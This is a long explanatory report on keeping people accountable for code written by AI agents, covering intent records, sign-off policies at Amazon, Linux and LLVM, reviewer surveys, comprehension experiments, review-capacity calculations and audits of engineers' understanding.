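Respondents agreed almost unanimously that developers should be accountable for an agent's mistakes. But 36% would give the review mainly or entirely to the agent, while only 6% would let it decide whether to ship. Some people evidently want to make the final decision based on a review they didn't do. Managers often do this, but it works only if they know enough to question the review.

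Splitting the work has changed more since 2025. The four practitioners did it themselves then, but more of the survey's respondents would now give it to the agent than keep it. When an agent divides a change, it also affects what the reviewer notices. The two changes that led the payments company to charge the wrong fees each looked harmless alone. Whoever approves such changes should see them together at least once.

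The survey asked who *should* do each task, so it records preferences, which may differ from what people do in practice. Ververs and colleagues recruited through their own contacts and LinkedIn, and 63% of the respondents who gave a country worked in Germany. They don't claim that the sample represents developers generally. The 2025 accounts may not be representative either, since they come from unusually capable programmers describing their own methods. Hashimoto can make the final judgement on his own feature because he knows what he wanted. At a larger firm, one person may want the feature, another may direct the agent and a third may approve the release, so the approver has to learn the feature's purpose from someone else or from a record.

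### Writing down the intent

Teams often fail to make that record. Storey uses the term intent debt for the loss or absence of written goals, constraints and reasons behind a system. Cognitive debt is a gap in what people understand, and either kind of debt can exist without the other. Lopopolo's team keeps plans and logs of decisions beside the code, so it may have little intent debt, but we can't infer from those records how much its seven engineers understand.

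A team can usually tidy up messy code years later, but Storey warns that if the intent behind the code is lost, it may be impossible to recover. Signs of this loss, she suggests, include a system that stops behaving as its owners believe it should, and agents that need long clarifications or produce correct solutions to the wrong problems. People may also gradually forget limits that only a few of them ever knew, such as a rule about privacy or speed.

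At the clinic firm, a few short records could have prevented most of the confusion. A specification defines what the software must do, and the one for the reminder service could have required a text for every patient, including those a clinic enters late. A constraint limits how the software may do it, for example by capping the load on the database. A decision record gives the reason for a choice, such as why the service reads every appointment, and lists the alternatives the team rejected. Without that list, an engineer might propose reading only recent changes and never learn that the team had already ruled it out.

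Some of these records can be tests. The firm could create an appointment under an old date and check that the patient still gets a text. If an agent later narrowed the search, the test would fail and point to the reason for the original design. Storey calls this executable intent. A failing test is harder to ignore than a written explanation, but it can't show why clinics enter appointments late.

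Storey reports that some practitioners see little value in recording how a system came to be as it is, because they think a team needs to know only what to change next and can reconstruct the rest. That is often true of a sales dashboard, but the clinic service's code could never have shown whether late entries were the reason for the wide search. People also disagree about who should write the records. An agent can produce them with very little effort, but some practitioners think their main value is the understanding that people gain by writing them. Storey is wary of having AI generate the explanations, because a team can then have all the documents and still not understand its system.

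Too many records cause trouble as well. Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance in one large file. The file took up space that agents needed for the task, and its rules quickly went out of date. The team replaced it with an index of about a hundred lines that points to separate documents, and an agent now looks for passages that no longer match the code. The payments company should probably write full decision records only for tier 1 and for choices that are hard to reverse.

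### A decision record for an agent's choice

Lopopolo's agents have to check the form of incoming data, but nobody told them how. He noticed that the model "seems to like Zod", a programming library that does such checks. Suppose that an agent at the payments company makes the same choice for refund requests. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use Zod to check every refund request before it reaches the ledger |
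| Who decided | The agent chose the library; the engineer directing it accepted the choice |
| Goal | The ledger must never act on a refund request that it could misread |
| Constraints | Amounts are whole numbers in the currency's smallest unit; a request with an unknown field fails |
| Reasons | The agent said that Zod would make the code shorter and the error messages clearer; nobody compared it with other libraries |
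| Rejected alternatives | Separate checks in each service, because two services already disagree about negative amounts; ignoring unknown fields, because a misspelt "partial" field could turn a partial refund into a full one |
| Unchecked assumption | Every shop's till sends amounts in the smallest unit |
| Reconsider if | A till supplier needs to send extra fields |

From this, a later engineer knows that if a new till sends an extra field and its refunds start to fail, she shouldn't fix the problem by ignoring every unknown field. She also knows that the company isn't strongly committed to Zod and that she can replace it if she keeps the constraints.

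She can't determine the agent's actual reason for choosing Zod from the record. Shorter code and clearer errors are plausible reasons, but the model may just tend to use that library and might have justified another one equally well. The entry is useful partly because it includes the fact that nobody compared the alternatives. Without that information, she might mistake a habit of the model for a considered decision and spend a week trying to preserve it.

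She also can't tell what the engineer and the agent failed to consider. The record doesn't mention duplicate requests for the same refund. The engineer and the agent may have discussed duplicates and known that another part of the system catches them, or they may never have thought of them. Someone who was there could tell her which. The company could add an entry about duplicates, but the record would always leave out some other possibility.

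The engineer who accepted the choice may also have learned something she didn't think to write down. Suppose she spotted the danger of ignoring unknown fields because she had once dealt with a shop that refunded a customer too much. When someone later proposes a similar shortcut for discounts, she may recognise the same danger at once. A newcomer who has read the record knows the rule for refunds, but may not see that discounts raise the same problem. Naur thought no document could supply this kind of recognition. The company can get it by asking the engineer, provided she followed the agent's reasoning when she accepted the change. If she only skimmed the finished record, she knows little more about the decision than the newcomer.

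## Signing off AI-written changes

Sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a change before it takes effect. Companies and open-source projects use it to keep people answerable for code that AI agents write, but they differ over who should sign and what the signer claims by signing. When the engineer at the payments company accepted Zod for refund requests, the log recorded her name, a date and the word "approved". The entry would look the same whether she had followed the agent's reasoning or skimmed the finished record.

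### What a signer claims

A signer could mean any of four things:

- She read the change.
- She tested it, or saw results from tests that she trusts.
- She understands it well enough to say why it works as it does.
- She will maintain it, or leads the team that will.

At the clinic firm, a colleague read the reminder service's code, a tester tested it, and the engineer approved it because it did what she had asked for. All three could honestly have signed for what they did. Nobody claimed to understand why the service read every appointment, and the firm never asked anyone to. But a manager who saw three names in the log would probably have assumed that at least one of them understood it.

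The signer promises to maintain the code, while her other claims are about what she has already done or learned. The promise gives her a reason to take those claims seriously, because she will have to repair the code at night if it fails. It lapses when she changes jobs, so the firm has to pass it to another named person.

Who signs affects which of these claims anyone can honestly make:

| Who signs | What she can usually claim | Main weakness |
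|---|---|---|
| The person who directed the agent | She wanted this behaviour and checked that she got it | She wants the change to go live, and may share the mistaken assumptions in her own request |
| A senior engineer | She read the change and saw no danger that she recognises | She may not know this component, and somebody else will maintain it |
| The component's owner | She understands the change and will maintain it | All changes to the component have to wait for her |
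| Two people | Each examined the change and reached her own judgement | Each may rely on the other |

The signature of the person who directed the AI agent is hard to do without, because that person may be the only one who knows what the agent was asked to do. But it is a poor safeguard on its own, because that person is not independent of the work. Aviation rules require someone other than the developer to check software whose failure would be most dangerous for the same reason.

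A senior engineer can often spot a danger that isn't visible in the code. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Spiros Xanthos, who runs the software company Resolve AI, says that very experienced developers have an intuition for how a live system behaves, while models work mainly from the code. But this intuition comes from years with a particular system. A senior engineer from another department might recognise a query that reads a whole table but not know that clinics enter appointments late.

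Two signatures can be better than one if they record separate judgements. Alami and colleagues interviewed 16 people and found that ordinary peer review can turn one person's responsibility into a shared one (cited in Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Plausible Is Not Enough*). Sharing responsibility helps when both people feel they must check the change, but does harm if each signs because they are relying on the other to check it.

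The payments company could avoid this by having its two signers vouch for different things. For a change to the ledger, the person who directed the agent would sign that the change does what she wanted and that she has seen the test results. The authorised designer would sign that she understands the change and will maintain it. Neither could then use the other's signature as an excuse. For the checkout, where the company requires only structural understanding, an engineer on the owning team could sign for the interfaces and for what must stay true. For an internal dashboard, the signature of the person who directed the agent would be enough.

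### Amazon's disputed rule

Amazon is the best-known example of a company that supposedly required senior engineers to sign off on AI-written code, but it says it never did. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four serious incidents on its retail website in a single week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times then reported on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president responsible for the site's technology. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper reported that Treadwell planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

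The newspaper also saw two versions of a document that staff had prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone removed the reference before the meeting.

Amazon replied in a public statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. It said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still said the cause was unrelated to AI, and blamed its own systems for letting one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

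Early accounts such as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the rule as already in force, and people still cite it that way. It is safer to say that a senior manager reportedly proposed the rule and that Amazon denies adopting it. The deleted reference suggests that somebody inside Amazon considered AI a bigger factor than the company admitted in its statement, though the draft may have been wrong.

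Later reports described different rules. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the systems that most directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to document each change to those systems and get two reviews before deploying it. The reset is consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. It also fits the "controlled friction" that, according to CNBC, Treadwell promised for the most critical parts of the shop.

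Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers in the autumn. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reports that they now emphasise results for customers over how much AI an engineer uses. Moore (2026), in *Amazon warns engineers just using more AI doesn't make them more productive*, covered the same message a week earlier. The revision doesn't affect who must approve changes, but it could make approval easier, because engineers who earn no credit for using more AI have less reason to send reviewers more code than they can read.

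The reported rule has two problems. It would have exempted senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes, although Willison, who has decades of experience, lost track of projects he had directed himself. It also might not have covered the one incident that Amazon admits involved AI, in which a person acted on bad advice. The rule would have applied only if she had considered the advice AI assistance and said so. The reported reset avoids both problems because it depends on what a change could damage.

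### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects have less control over their contributors than Amazon has over its staff. A stranger can send a change, answer no questions and never return, leaving volunteers to maintain the code. Several projects have therefore written rules for contributors who submit work produced by AI.

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have long had to add a "Signed-off-by" line to each change, certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* policy forbids AI agents from adding the line because only a human can legally make this certification. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add her own line and take full responsibility for the contribution.

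The sign-off line began as a claim about where code came from. For AI-written code, the policy also ties it to a claim that somebody read all of it. Hansen (2026) introduced the kernel's companion guidelines on tool-generated content in a January note, *Documentation*, and insists that they contain no fundamentally new rules and only clarify what the community has expected for years.

The policy came out of a meeting of the kernel's maintainers in late 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they decided to insist on human accountability, discourage purely machine-generated submissions and have contributors disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pressed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it.

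Disclosure has proved less settled than responsibility. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* apply when a tool, rather than someone in the chain of signers, created a meaningful amount of a contribution, such as when a chatbot generates a new function for sorting a list. The version of the kernel policy that shipped with Linux 7.0 calls for an "Assisted-by" line that names the agent and the model version. Another copy of the policy calls only for "LLM" (large language model). A patch sent to the Linux Kernel Mailing List proposed dropping the attribution section while keeping all the submitter's duties.

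Naming the model and having a person sign serve different purposes. If a model turns out to make a certain mistake often, a line naming its version lets maintainers search for other changes it wrote, which "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't. But when maintainers need someone to repair the code, they need the person who signed, not the model's name.

Under the policy of LLVM, a project that makes compilers and related tools, contributors must read and review everything a language model wrote before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor is always the author, is fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it during review. The project advises newcomers to start with small changes that they can fully understand.

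An earlier draft of LLVM's policy on AI-generated code used the phrase "owning the contribution". It's FOSS reports that the final version replaced such vague phrases with duties to review the work and answer questions about it. This was a sensible change, because a reviewer can check whether a contributor is able to explain why a loop stops one step early, but can't tell whether they "own" the code. It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* notes that contributors must also name the tool they used.

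A contributor can get around the policy by pasting the reviewer's question into the same AI and sending back its reply. DevClass interprets the policy as requiring contributors to answer without going back to the AI that generated the code. The project can't watch contributors answer, but it can make this workaround less convenient by asking follow-up questions in a live conversation. KiCad, a project that makes circuit design software, approaches the same problem through disclosure. Its *Tool-Generated Content Policy* covers AI-written descriptions, design proposals and comments as well as code.

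LLVM also forbids agents from submitting changes without a human's approval, and bans AI from the simple tasks reserved for beginners, because those tasks are there to help people learn. Some members still find the policy too permissive, and one called it a betrayal of the project's duty of care to its users. Their objection has some force, since the policy does more to protect reviewers' time than to protect users from subtle faults that both contributor and reviewer miss.

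### What reviewers say, and what an experiment found

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who review code, and most of them had reviewed more than 20 changes written by AI. They found many of them through public projects where agents were known to be active, and others through established open-source projects and LinkedIn. Each person answered matched questions about changes that people had written and changes that AI had mostly written. The answers differed widely:

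| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if one part stays unverified | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
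| Pause the review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Based on each person's two ratings, 64.9% trusted AI-written changes less, 24.3% trusted both kinds equally, and 10.9% trusted AI-written changes more. Experience made little difference.

Relying less on tests is understandable when the agent also wrote them. If the agent gets the refund rules wrong, it may write a test that checks for the wrong refund, and the test will pass. Some respondents complained of shallow tests and overconfident explanations. They were more likely to run AI-written code themselves than a colleague's code, and about a fifth sometimes rewrote part of the logic to check it, roughly twice as many as for a colleague's code.

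Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 29.7% mentioned the lack of an accountable author who could explain the change, defend it, maintain it or answer questions. When deciding how far to trust such a change, 57.5% considered the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, while 32.3% considered the tool's reputation. For AI-written code, 50.0% asked for clarification, compared with 70.9% for human-written code. Rahman and colleagues suggest that an explanation from the person who prompted the AI doesn't fully replace one from an author. Adding a person's name to an AI-written change won't satisfy these reviewers if that person can't tell them anything useful about it.

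These answers are all self-reported. The questions put the two kinds of change side by side, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast, although they could always answer that they treated both alike. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some reason to doubt the answers. In it, Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers a proposed revision to some code and asked whether they would accept it. Some saw a label attributing the revision to a person, others saw one attributing it to an AI, and the code varied in complexity. The label had no statistically supported effect on what the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

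The survey and the experiment don't strictly contradict each other. A reviewer who sees a single labelled revision has no contributor to question and will never have to maintain the code, so the concerns about ownership hardly arise. Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In one with 37 students, reviewers accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. In another, 28 students put more effort into checking code, and performed better in at least some respects, when they knew that it came from a language model.

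Still, the experiment gives firms reason to doubt that an "AI-generated" label will make their reviewers more careful. A label is useful for tracing faults later, but complexity is probably a better reason to require a stricter sign-off. The payments company could send back a ledger change that is too complicated for its authorised designer to follow, even if the change passes every test, and tell the agent to write a simpler version.

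Checking code also doesn't guarantee that people understand it. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Jahan, Alam and colleagues surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and interviewed 20 of them. In all, 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-generated code, and manual review was the most common method. Participants still worried that they understood their code less and that reviewing it took too much effort.

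### How much code people can read

An approver who signs that she read a change must have had time to read it. The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, came to 535,496 lines in 11 days, far more than one person could read in that time. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, which is fairly generous for code that she has to judge as well as read, a reviewer would need about 1,785 hours. Eleven days contain only 264 hours, so even if she never slept, she would get through about 15% of the code. A team whose members each read for 20 hours a week would need about 57 people to keep up.

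A port is easier than most software to check without reading all the code, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The figure is therefore not evidence that the port was reckless, but it does show that no small team could honestly have signed a statement that it had read all the code before the port was finished.

The payments company works on a smaller scale. Suppose its engineers can spare 180 hours a week for review, and that they read tier 1 code at 150 lines an hour, half the ordinary rate, because they have to understand every choice. This rate is also an assumption. The week then looks like this:

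| Code | Lines a week | Lines read an hour | Hours needed | Hours available | Lines read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 20,000 | 150 | 133 | 133 | 20,000 |
| Tier 2 | 50,000 | 300 | 167 | 47 | 14,000 |
| Tier 3 | 130,000 | 300 | 433 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewing the ledger and authentication takes almost three-quarters of the reviewers' time. In the rest, they can read 14,000 of the 50,000 changed lines in the checkout and other customer-facing parts, leaving 36,000 unread. The company requires only behavioural understanding of its internal tools, so it never planned to have people read the changes to their code.

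Even the first row is optimistic, because only the two authorised designers and their deputies are supposed to understand tier 1 fully. Each of the four would have to read for more than 33 hours a week, as well as keeping their records of the ledger's rules, assessing suppliers and practising repairs. If each can read for 20 hours, they can cover 12,000 lines between them and should refuse the other 8,000.

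The answer also depends heavily on the assumed reading rates. If reviewers could read 250 lines an hour in tier 1 and 500 in tier 2, they could read both tiers in full in exactly 180 hours. Below about 111 lines an hour, they couldn't finish even tier 1 in that time. The company should therefore measure its own reviewers' rate before planning around anyone else's, ideally by planting a few faults in copies of real changes and seeing how fast reviewers can read and still find them.

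A second full reading makes the shortage worse. If the company adopted LLVM's rule for tier 1, the person who directed the agent would read every line before the authorised designer did, and the two readings would take 267 hours. This is another reason for the signers to make different claims. The person who directed the agent can check the purpose and the test results without repeating the designer's reading, though the company then relies on only one person's account of the code.

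### Fewer changes, more reviewers or other evidence

The payments company is 120 hours short if it wants people to read everything in its top two tiers. It can ask its agents for less code, find more reviewers, or rely on something other than human reading for some of the code.

Asking for less code is the easiest option to implement, since a manager can set a weekly limit today. The limit should apply to hours of review, because engineers would get around a limit on the number of changes by combining several into one. If the company accepts only 12,000 lines of ledger changes, it frees 53 hours, enough for its reviewers to read another 16,000 lines of the checkout. Some of the code may be unnecessary anyway. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 27.2% of the respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve mentioned needless complexity, duplication or code that would be hard to maintain.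 An agent that reuses an existing function instead of writing another saves its reviewers time and leaves the next engineer with less to learn.

A limit on AI-written changes would slow down a company that bought agents to work faster, and a competitor without a limit may release its features first. The company may reasonably accept that delay for changes to the ledger but not for changes to the checkout's layout. If it keeps the same speed and the same reviewers, though, it can't truthfully keep telling the board that a person has read everything.

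Hiring more reviewers would also close the gap, at least for a time. At 20 hours a week each, the company would need six more people for tier 2. They would start without the knowledge needed for a useful review, such as what the checkout should do when the ledger doesn't respond, and teaching them would take time from the same 180 hours. Agents can also increase their output much faster than a company can hire. If the amount of code doubled next year, tiers 1 and 2 would need 600 hours of review a week.

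Having more senior engineers sign off changes, as the reported Amazon rule would have required, takes time from the people who have the least to spare, and doesn't by itself create more. Those engineers, like Bainbridge's operators, might also lose skills they no longer practise.

Code that nobody has read can still be accepted on other evidence, such as tests, a second AI reviewer, or limits on what the code can do. For some of the 36,000 unread lines, this may be better than a tired person's glance, and a firm that uses agents at this rate will have to rely on it for some changes. But what someone can honestly sign depends on the evidence they used. If the company accepts a new receipt page because the page passed its tests and has no access to the ledger, the log should record both facts, name the person who decided they were enough, and state that nobody read the code.

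The person who made that decision is still accountable for it. But if the company makes her click "approve" under wording that says she reviewed the change, it creates a false record and someone to blame, and the approver becomes a moral crumple zone. The false record also hides the shortage from the people who could fix it. A manager who sees 36,000 lines marked "unread" every week can decide whether to hire, slow down or accept the risk, but she has no reason to consider this if she sees 50,000 lines marked "approved".

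## Checking that the accountable person understands

When the payments company's authorised designer signs a change to the ledger, she claims to understand it. Her manager may believe her because she sounds sure, her name is on most of the ledger's changes, and the tests pass, but all of that could be true of someone who couldn't repair the ledger.

The accountable person may be confident only because nothing has gone wrong yet. Her name on a change used to mean that she had made the decisions in it, but now it may just mean that she asked for it. The clinic firm's reminder service passed its tests, but tests only compare a program's behaviour with the answers somebody expected. They can't show whether anyone knows why those answers are right.

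### An experiment with planted faults

In November 2026, Oertel and colleagues reported an experiment on how well people understand code they have just produced. They analysed results from 35 students, academic staff and professional developers, all of whom knew at least basic Java. Each participant received three small tasks: removing the last line break from a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They wrote one program alone and another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of the third. The researchers used a crossover design, varying which task was done in which way, so that they could compare each person's results across the three conditions.

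The participants did not know that their understanding would be tested. The experimenter planted four faults in each program a participant had produced, such as a reversed condition or a count that was off by one, and five in a ready-made program for the third task. The participants then had to find the faults without help.

| | Self-written code | Code written with the model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
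| Average share of faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per fault found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |

On average, people spent 20% less time on self-written code and found 11% more of the faults in it. The researchers' statistical test instead compared the time taken per fault found, which was about 22% lower for self-written code (p = 0.043). That result is barely significant by the usual standard, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 38%. The advantage of model-assisted code over unseen code was much clearer (p < 0.001), so people who direct a chat model do learn something about what it writes.

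The model also cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to less than 15, and this difference was significant too. For a program this small, saving ten minutes seems worth taking thirty seconds longer to find a fault. It seems less worthwhile for a payments ledger, where a missed fault can do far more harm than the time saved is worth.

Understanding was worst among participants who took most of their lines of code from the model and copied the task description into their prompts. The analysis was exploratory, and participants who already found the task hard may have relied on the model more. In interviews, ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, including one who said he was done once the tests passed.

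Every program had passed the researchers' tests before the fault hunt, so the tests couldn't show which participants understood their code. Participants' confidence ratings were more informative than the tests. A rating one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault (p = 0.041), although 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings scored both of their programs the same. But these participants had nothing to lose by admitting a gap in their understanding, unlike a designer whose post depends on understanding the ledger.

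The experiment differs greatly from the payments company's situation. Each task needed only one method, a short named block of code. Participants used a chat window, whereas a modern agent edits many files and runs its own tests. The model was small enough to run on the researchers' own equipment and never solved the grade task at the first attempt when they tried it, so participants may have had to engage with the code more than users of a better model would. Memory also helped participants, who said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in programs they wrote themselves and 34% of those they found in programs written with the model. At the payments company, nobody will remember the ledger line by line after a year.

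### Agents, chatbots and unfamiliar libraries

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits code directly. They had 54 computer science students build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used the agent, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their own programs, mostly from memory:

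| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | < 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.916 |

Guessing would have scored 50% on the second question, so agent users barely recognised programs they had submitted minutes earlier. Yet their programs met more of the requirements than the chatbot users' programs. Among agent users, beginners submitted code as accurate as stronger programmers' code but understood it less well.

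The groups did not differ significantly when they had to extend their programs without the agent. Balepur and colleagues think the agent users' better starting code made up for their weaker understanding. This should reassure a firm whose code is clear and whose next change is small. Agent users who approved edits file by file scored higher than those who let edits through automatically, but only a handful of students did either, and those who approved file by file knew more to begin with.

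Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied the slightly different question of how well people learn a new tool. Their 52 participants, most of them working developers, completed two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. According to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and sells coding agents, those with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz and the others 67% (p = 0.010). The largest gap was on questions about debugging. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, partly because some participants spent many minutes composing questions for it.

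Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. Two others also had the assistant write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. With groups this small, the difference is only suggestive.

Two smaller studies found no clear loss. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. With GitHub Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, and their comprehension scores didn't change detectably (p = 0.59). But they all worked without Copilot first, so they knew the application better when they used Copilot, which could have hidden some harm. Students with higher comprehension looked back at their newly written code 4.7 times as often as the others.

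According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also found no major difference in comprehension among 21 participants. But the study identified a group of "AI-steered" developers, who performed well only with AI and struggled to explain their work or apply it elsewhere. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes a related study in which people with only a medium grasp of a system used AI to finish a task that similar people could not finish without it.

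The experiments give good reason to think that people can now produce working code with less understanding than they used to need. They don't show that everyone who uses AI understands less, and how people use a model may matter as much as whether they use one. Most participants were students, the tasks took an hour or two at most, and the models were well behind those of late 2026. Nobody has tested an owner's understanding of a large system that agents have been changing for a year. A firm can't infer from these studies whether its designer understands the ledger, so it has to check for itself.

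### What practitioners propose

The 76 sources that Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed contain several ideas for measuring cognitive debt. Some practitioners want developers to explain a change before merging it, including how it can fail and why they chose that approach. One source describes an agent that quizzes the developer and blocks the change until she can explain it. Another proposes a quarterly audit in which the team lists the files that change most often, notes which ones AI wrote, and tests whether two engineers can explain each one.

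Requiring two engineers to understand the code is sensible because one may leave. But an audit of the busiest files would miss authentication code that nobody has touched for two years, and the people who understood it may already be gone.

Other practitioners watch reliability figures, such as how long the team takes to recover from a failure, how many changes cause one, and how often the team withdraws a change because nobody understood an unusual case. These figures are easy to collect, but they reveal a problem only after it has caused damage, and they depend on many things besides how well people understand the system. Agents can also distort them. If an agent repairs most failures within minutes, the average recovery time will fall even as the engineers forget how the system works. The company could instead record how long people take to restore the system when the agent can't.

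A manager may notice early signs that engineers don't understand a system. They avoid certain parts of it, or paste an error message into a chat without first guessing its cause. They add features easily but struggle to fix a function that is six months old. Another possible measure is the share of the system's rules that nobody can explain the reasons for.

These proposals come from practitioners, and hardly anyone has tested them. The reviewers call for research to validate the measures and find out whether the practices work. One of their sources concedes that its metrics measure the infrastructure for understanding, not the understanding itself.

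### How a regulator tests reactor operators

Nuclear regulators have examined individuals for decades. In the United States, nobody may operate the controls of a power reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Part 55 of its regulations has long required candidates to pass a written examination and an operating test. In the operating test, conducted partly on a simulator, candidates must show that they understand the plant and can carry out the necessary actions. Senior operators must also know the plant's operating limits and the basis for them. The operating company may write the questions, but the regulator must approve them.

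After passing, operators must follow a continuous requalification programme in cycles of no more than two years, with a comprehensive written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to licensed duties. The licence lasts six years and ends sooner if the operator leaves the company.

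A software firm could copy several features of this scheme. The licence covers a particular plant, so experience elsewhere doesn't replace it. Candidates have to perform tasks as well as answer questions, and the regulator assumes that unused knowledge fades. Someone other than the candidate's employer helps decide what counts as passing.

The comparison has limits. Operators learn to run a plant safely, but the design authority, not the operator, has to know why it was designed that way. A plant also changes slowly enough for an examination to stay relevant for a year, while agents may rewrite much of the ledger in that time.

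### An audit for the payments company

Suppose that once a quarter, someone outside the ledger and authentication teams picks 20 tier 1 modules at random. A module here is a part small enough to explain in one sitting, such as the code that calculates refunds. The authorised designer who holds each module gets an hour's notice, then spends two hours with an examiner. The deputies have a separate audit.

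| Task | Example for the refund module | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Say why refunds round in the shop's favour and what the code assumes about currencies | The reasons match the contract and the records, and she admits what she doesn't know |
| Predict | Write down what will happen to a refund in Kuwaiti dinars, which have three decimal places, and to a request that arrives twice | Her answers match what happens when the examiner runs both cases on a copy |
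| Repair | Fix a planted fault on a copy without an agent, then choose between two repairs that an agent wrote, one of which passes the tests but breaks the rounding rule | The fix works, and she rejects the bad repair for the right reason |

The accountable person has to pass all three tasks (explaining the code, predicting the effects of a change, and repairing a fault) because each is unreliable alone. An articulate person can explain code well without being able to change it. In Balepur's study, people who used agents predicted the effects of a change as well as those who used chatbots, but were worse at saying what the code was for. Participants in the planted-fault experiment found two-thirds of the faults in programs they had never seen, so a successful repair may show only that someone is a good programmer. The company can check this by giving the same repair to a capable engineer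 from another team. If that engineer does just as well, either the task was too easy or the module is so clear that losing the accountable person would do little harm.

Choosing between two repairs is closest to the designer's daily work, because she decides every day whether to believe an agent and will rarely have to fix the ledger alone.

If all 20 modules pass, the company can be 95% confident only that the share of tier 1 modules without a competent holder is no higher than about 14%, or one in seven. If that share is *p*, the chance that a random draw of 20 contains none of those modules is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%.

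| Modules sampled | Failures | Share that could still lack a competent holder, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The calculation assumes that tier 1 has many more than 20 modules. If it has only 120, the limit falls from 14% to 12.5%, or 15 modules. The calculation also assumes that the tasks catch everyone who doesn't understand. If they miss one such person in five, the 14% limit rises to about 17%.

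At two hours each for the designer and the examiner, auditing 20 modules takes 80 hours a quarter, and auditing 59 would take 236. The company has 180 hours a week for all its reviewing, so it has time for the smaller audit, but the larger one would cut noticeably into its other reviews. Because agents keep changing tier 1 code, the company can't reliably combine results from several quarters. Three perfect quarters would cover 60 modules, but a pass in March is weak evidence about a module that agents rewrote in May. The company may also want to test modules that worry it, such as one just assigned to a new person. Those tests are worth doing, but the company should leave their results out of the calculation, which works only for modules drawn at random.

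### How people get round the checks

People who know that a check is coming will prepare for it, and some will cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% still did despite explicit warnings. In a later pilot, some participants scrolled back and forth through the quiz to work out answers from the wording of other questions. The participants were paid strangers with little at stake. An engineer whose authority depends on the result has a stronger reason to cheat, though colleagues are also more likely to notice.

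A developer can use another AI session to answer the quiz that an agent sets before each merge, and LLVM's rule about answering reviewers has the same weakness. The agent may also accept a confident answer that merely repeats what the code does. The quarterly audit avoids most of these problems by putting an examiner in the room. The examiner should hand over the faulty copy without its version history, or the designer could find the planted fault by comparing the copy with yesterday's code.

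Cramming is harder to judge. If the designer uses her hour's notice to read an agent's summary of the refund module and comes to understand it, the company benefits because the accountable person now understands that module. But the company learns less about the modules it didn't draw, because she would have needed the same hour for each of them. Short notice and questions about unusual cases reduce this problem but don't remove it.

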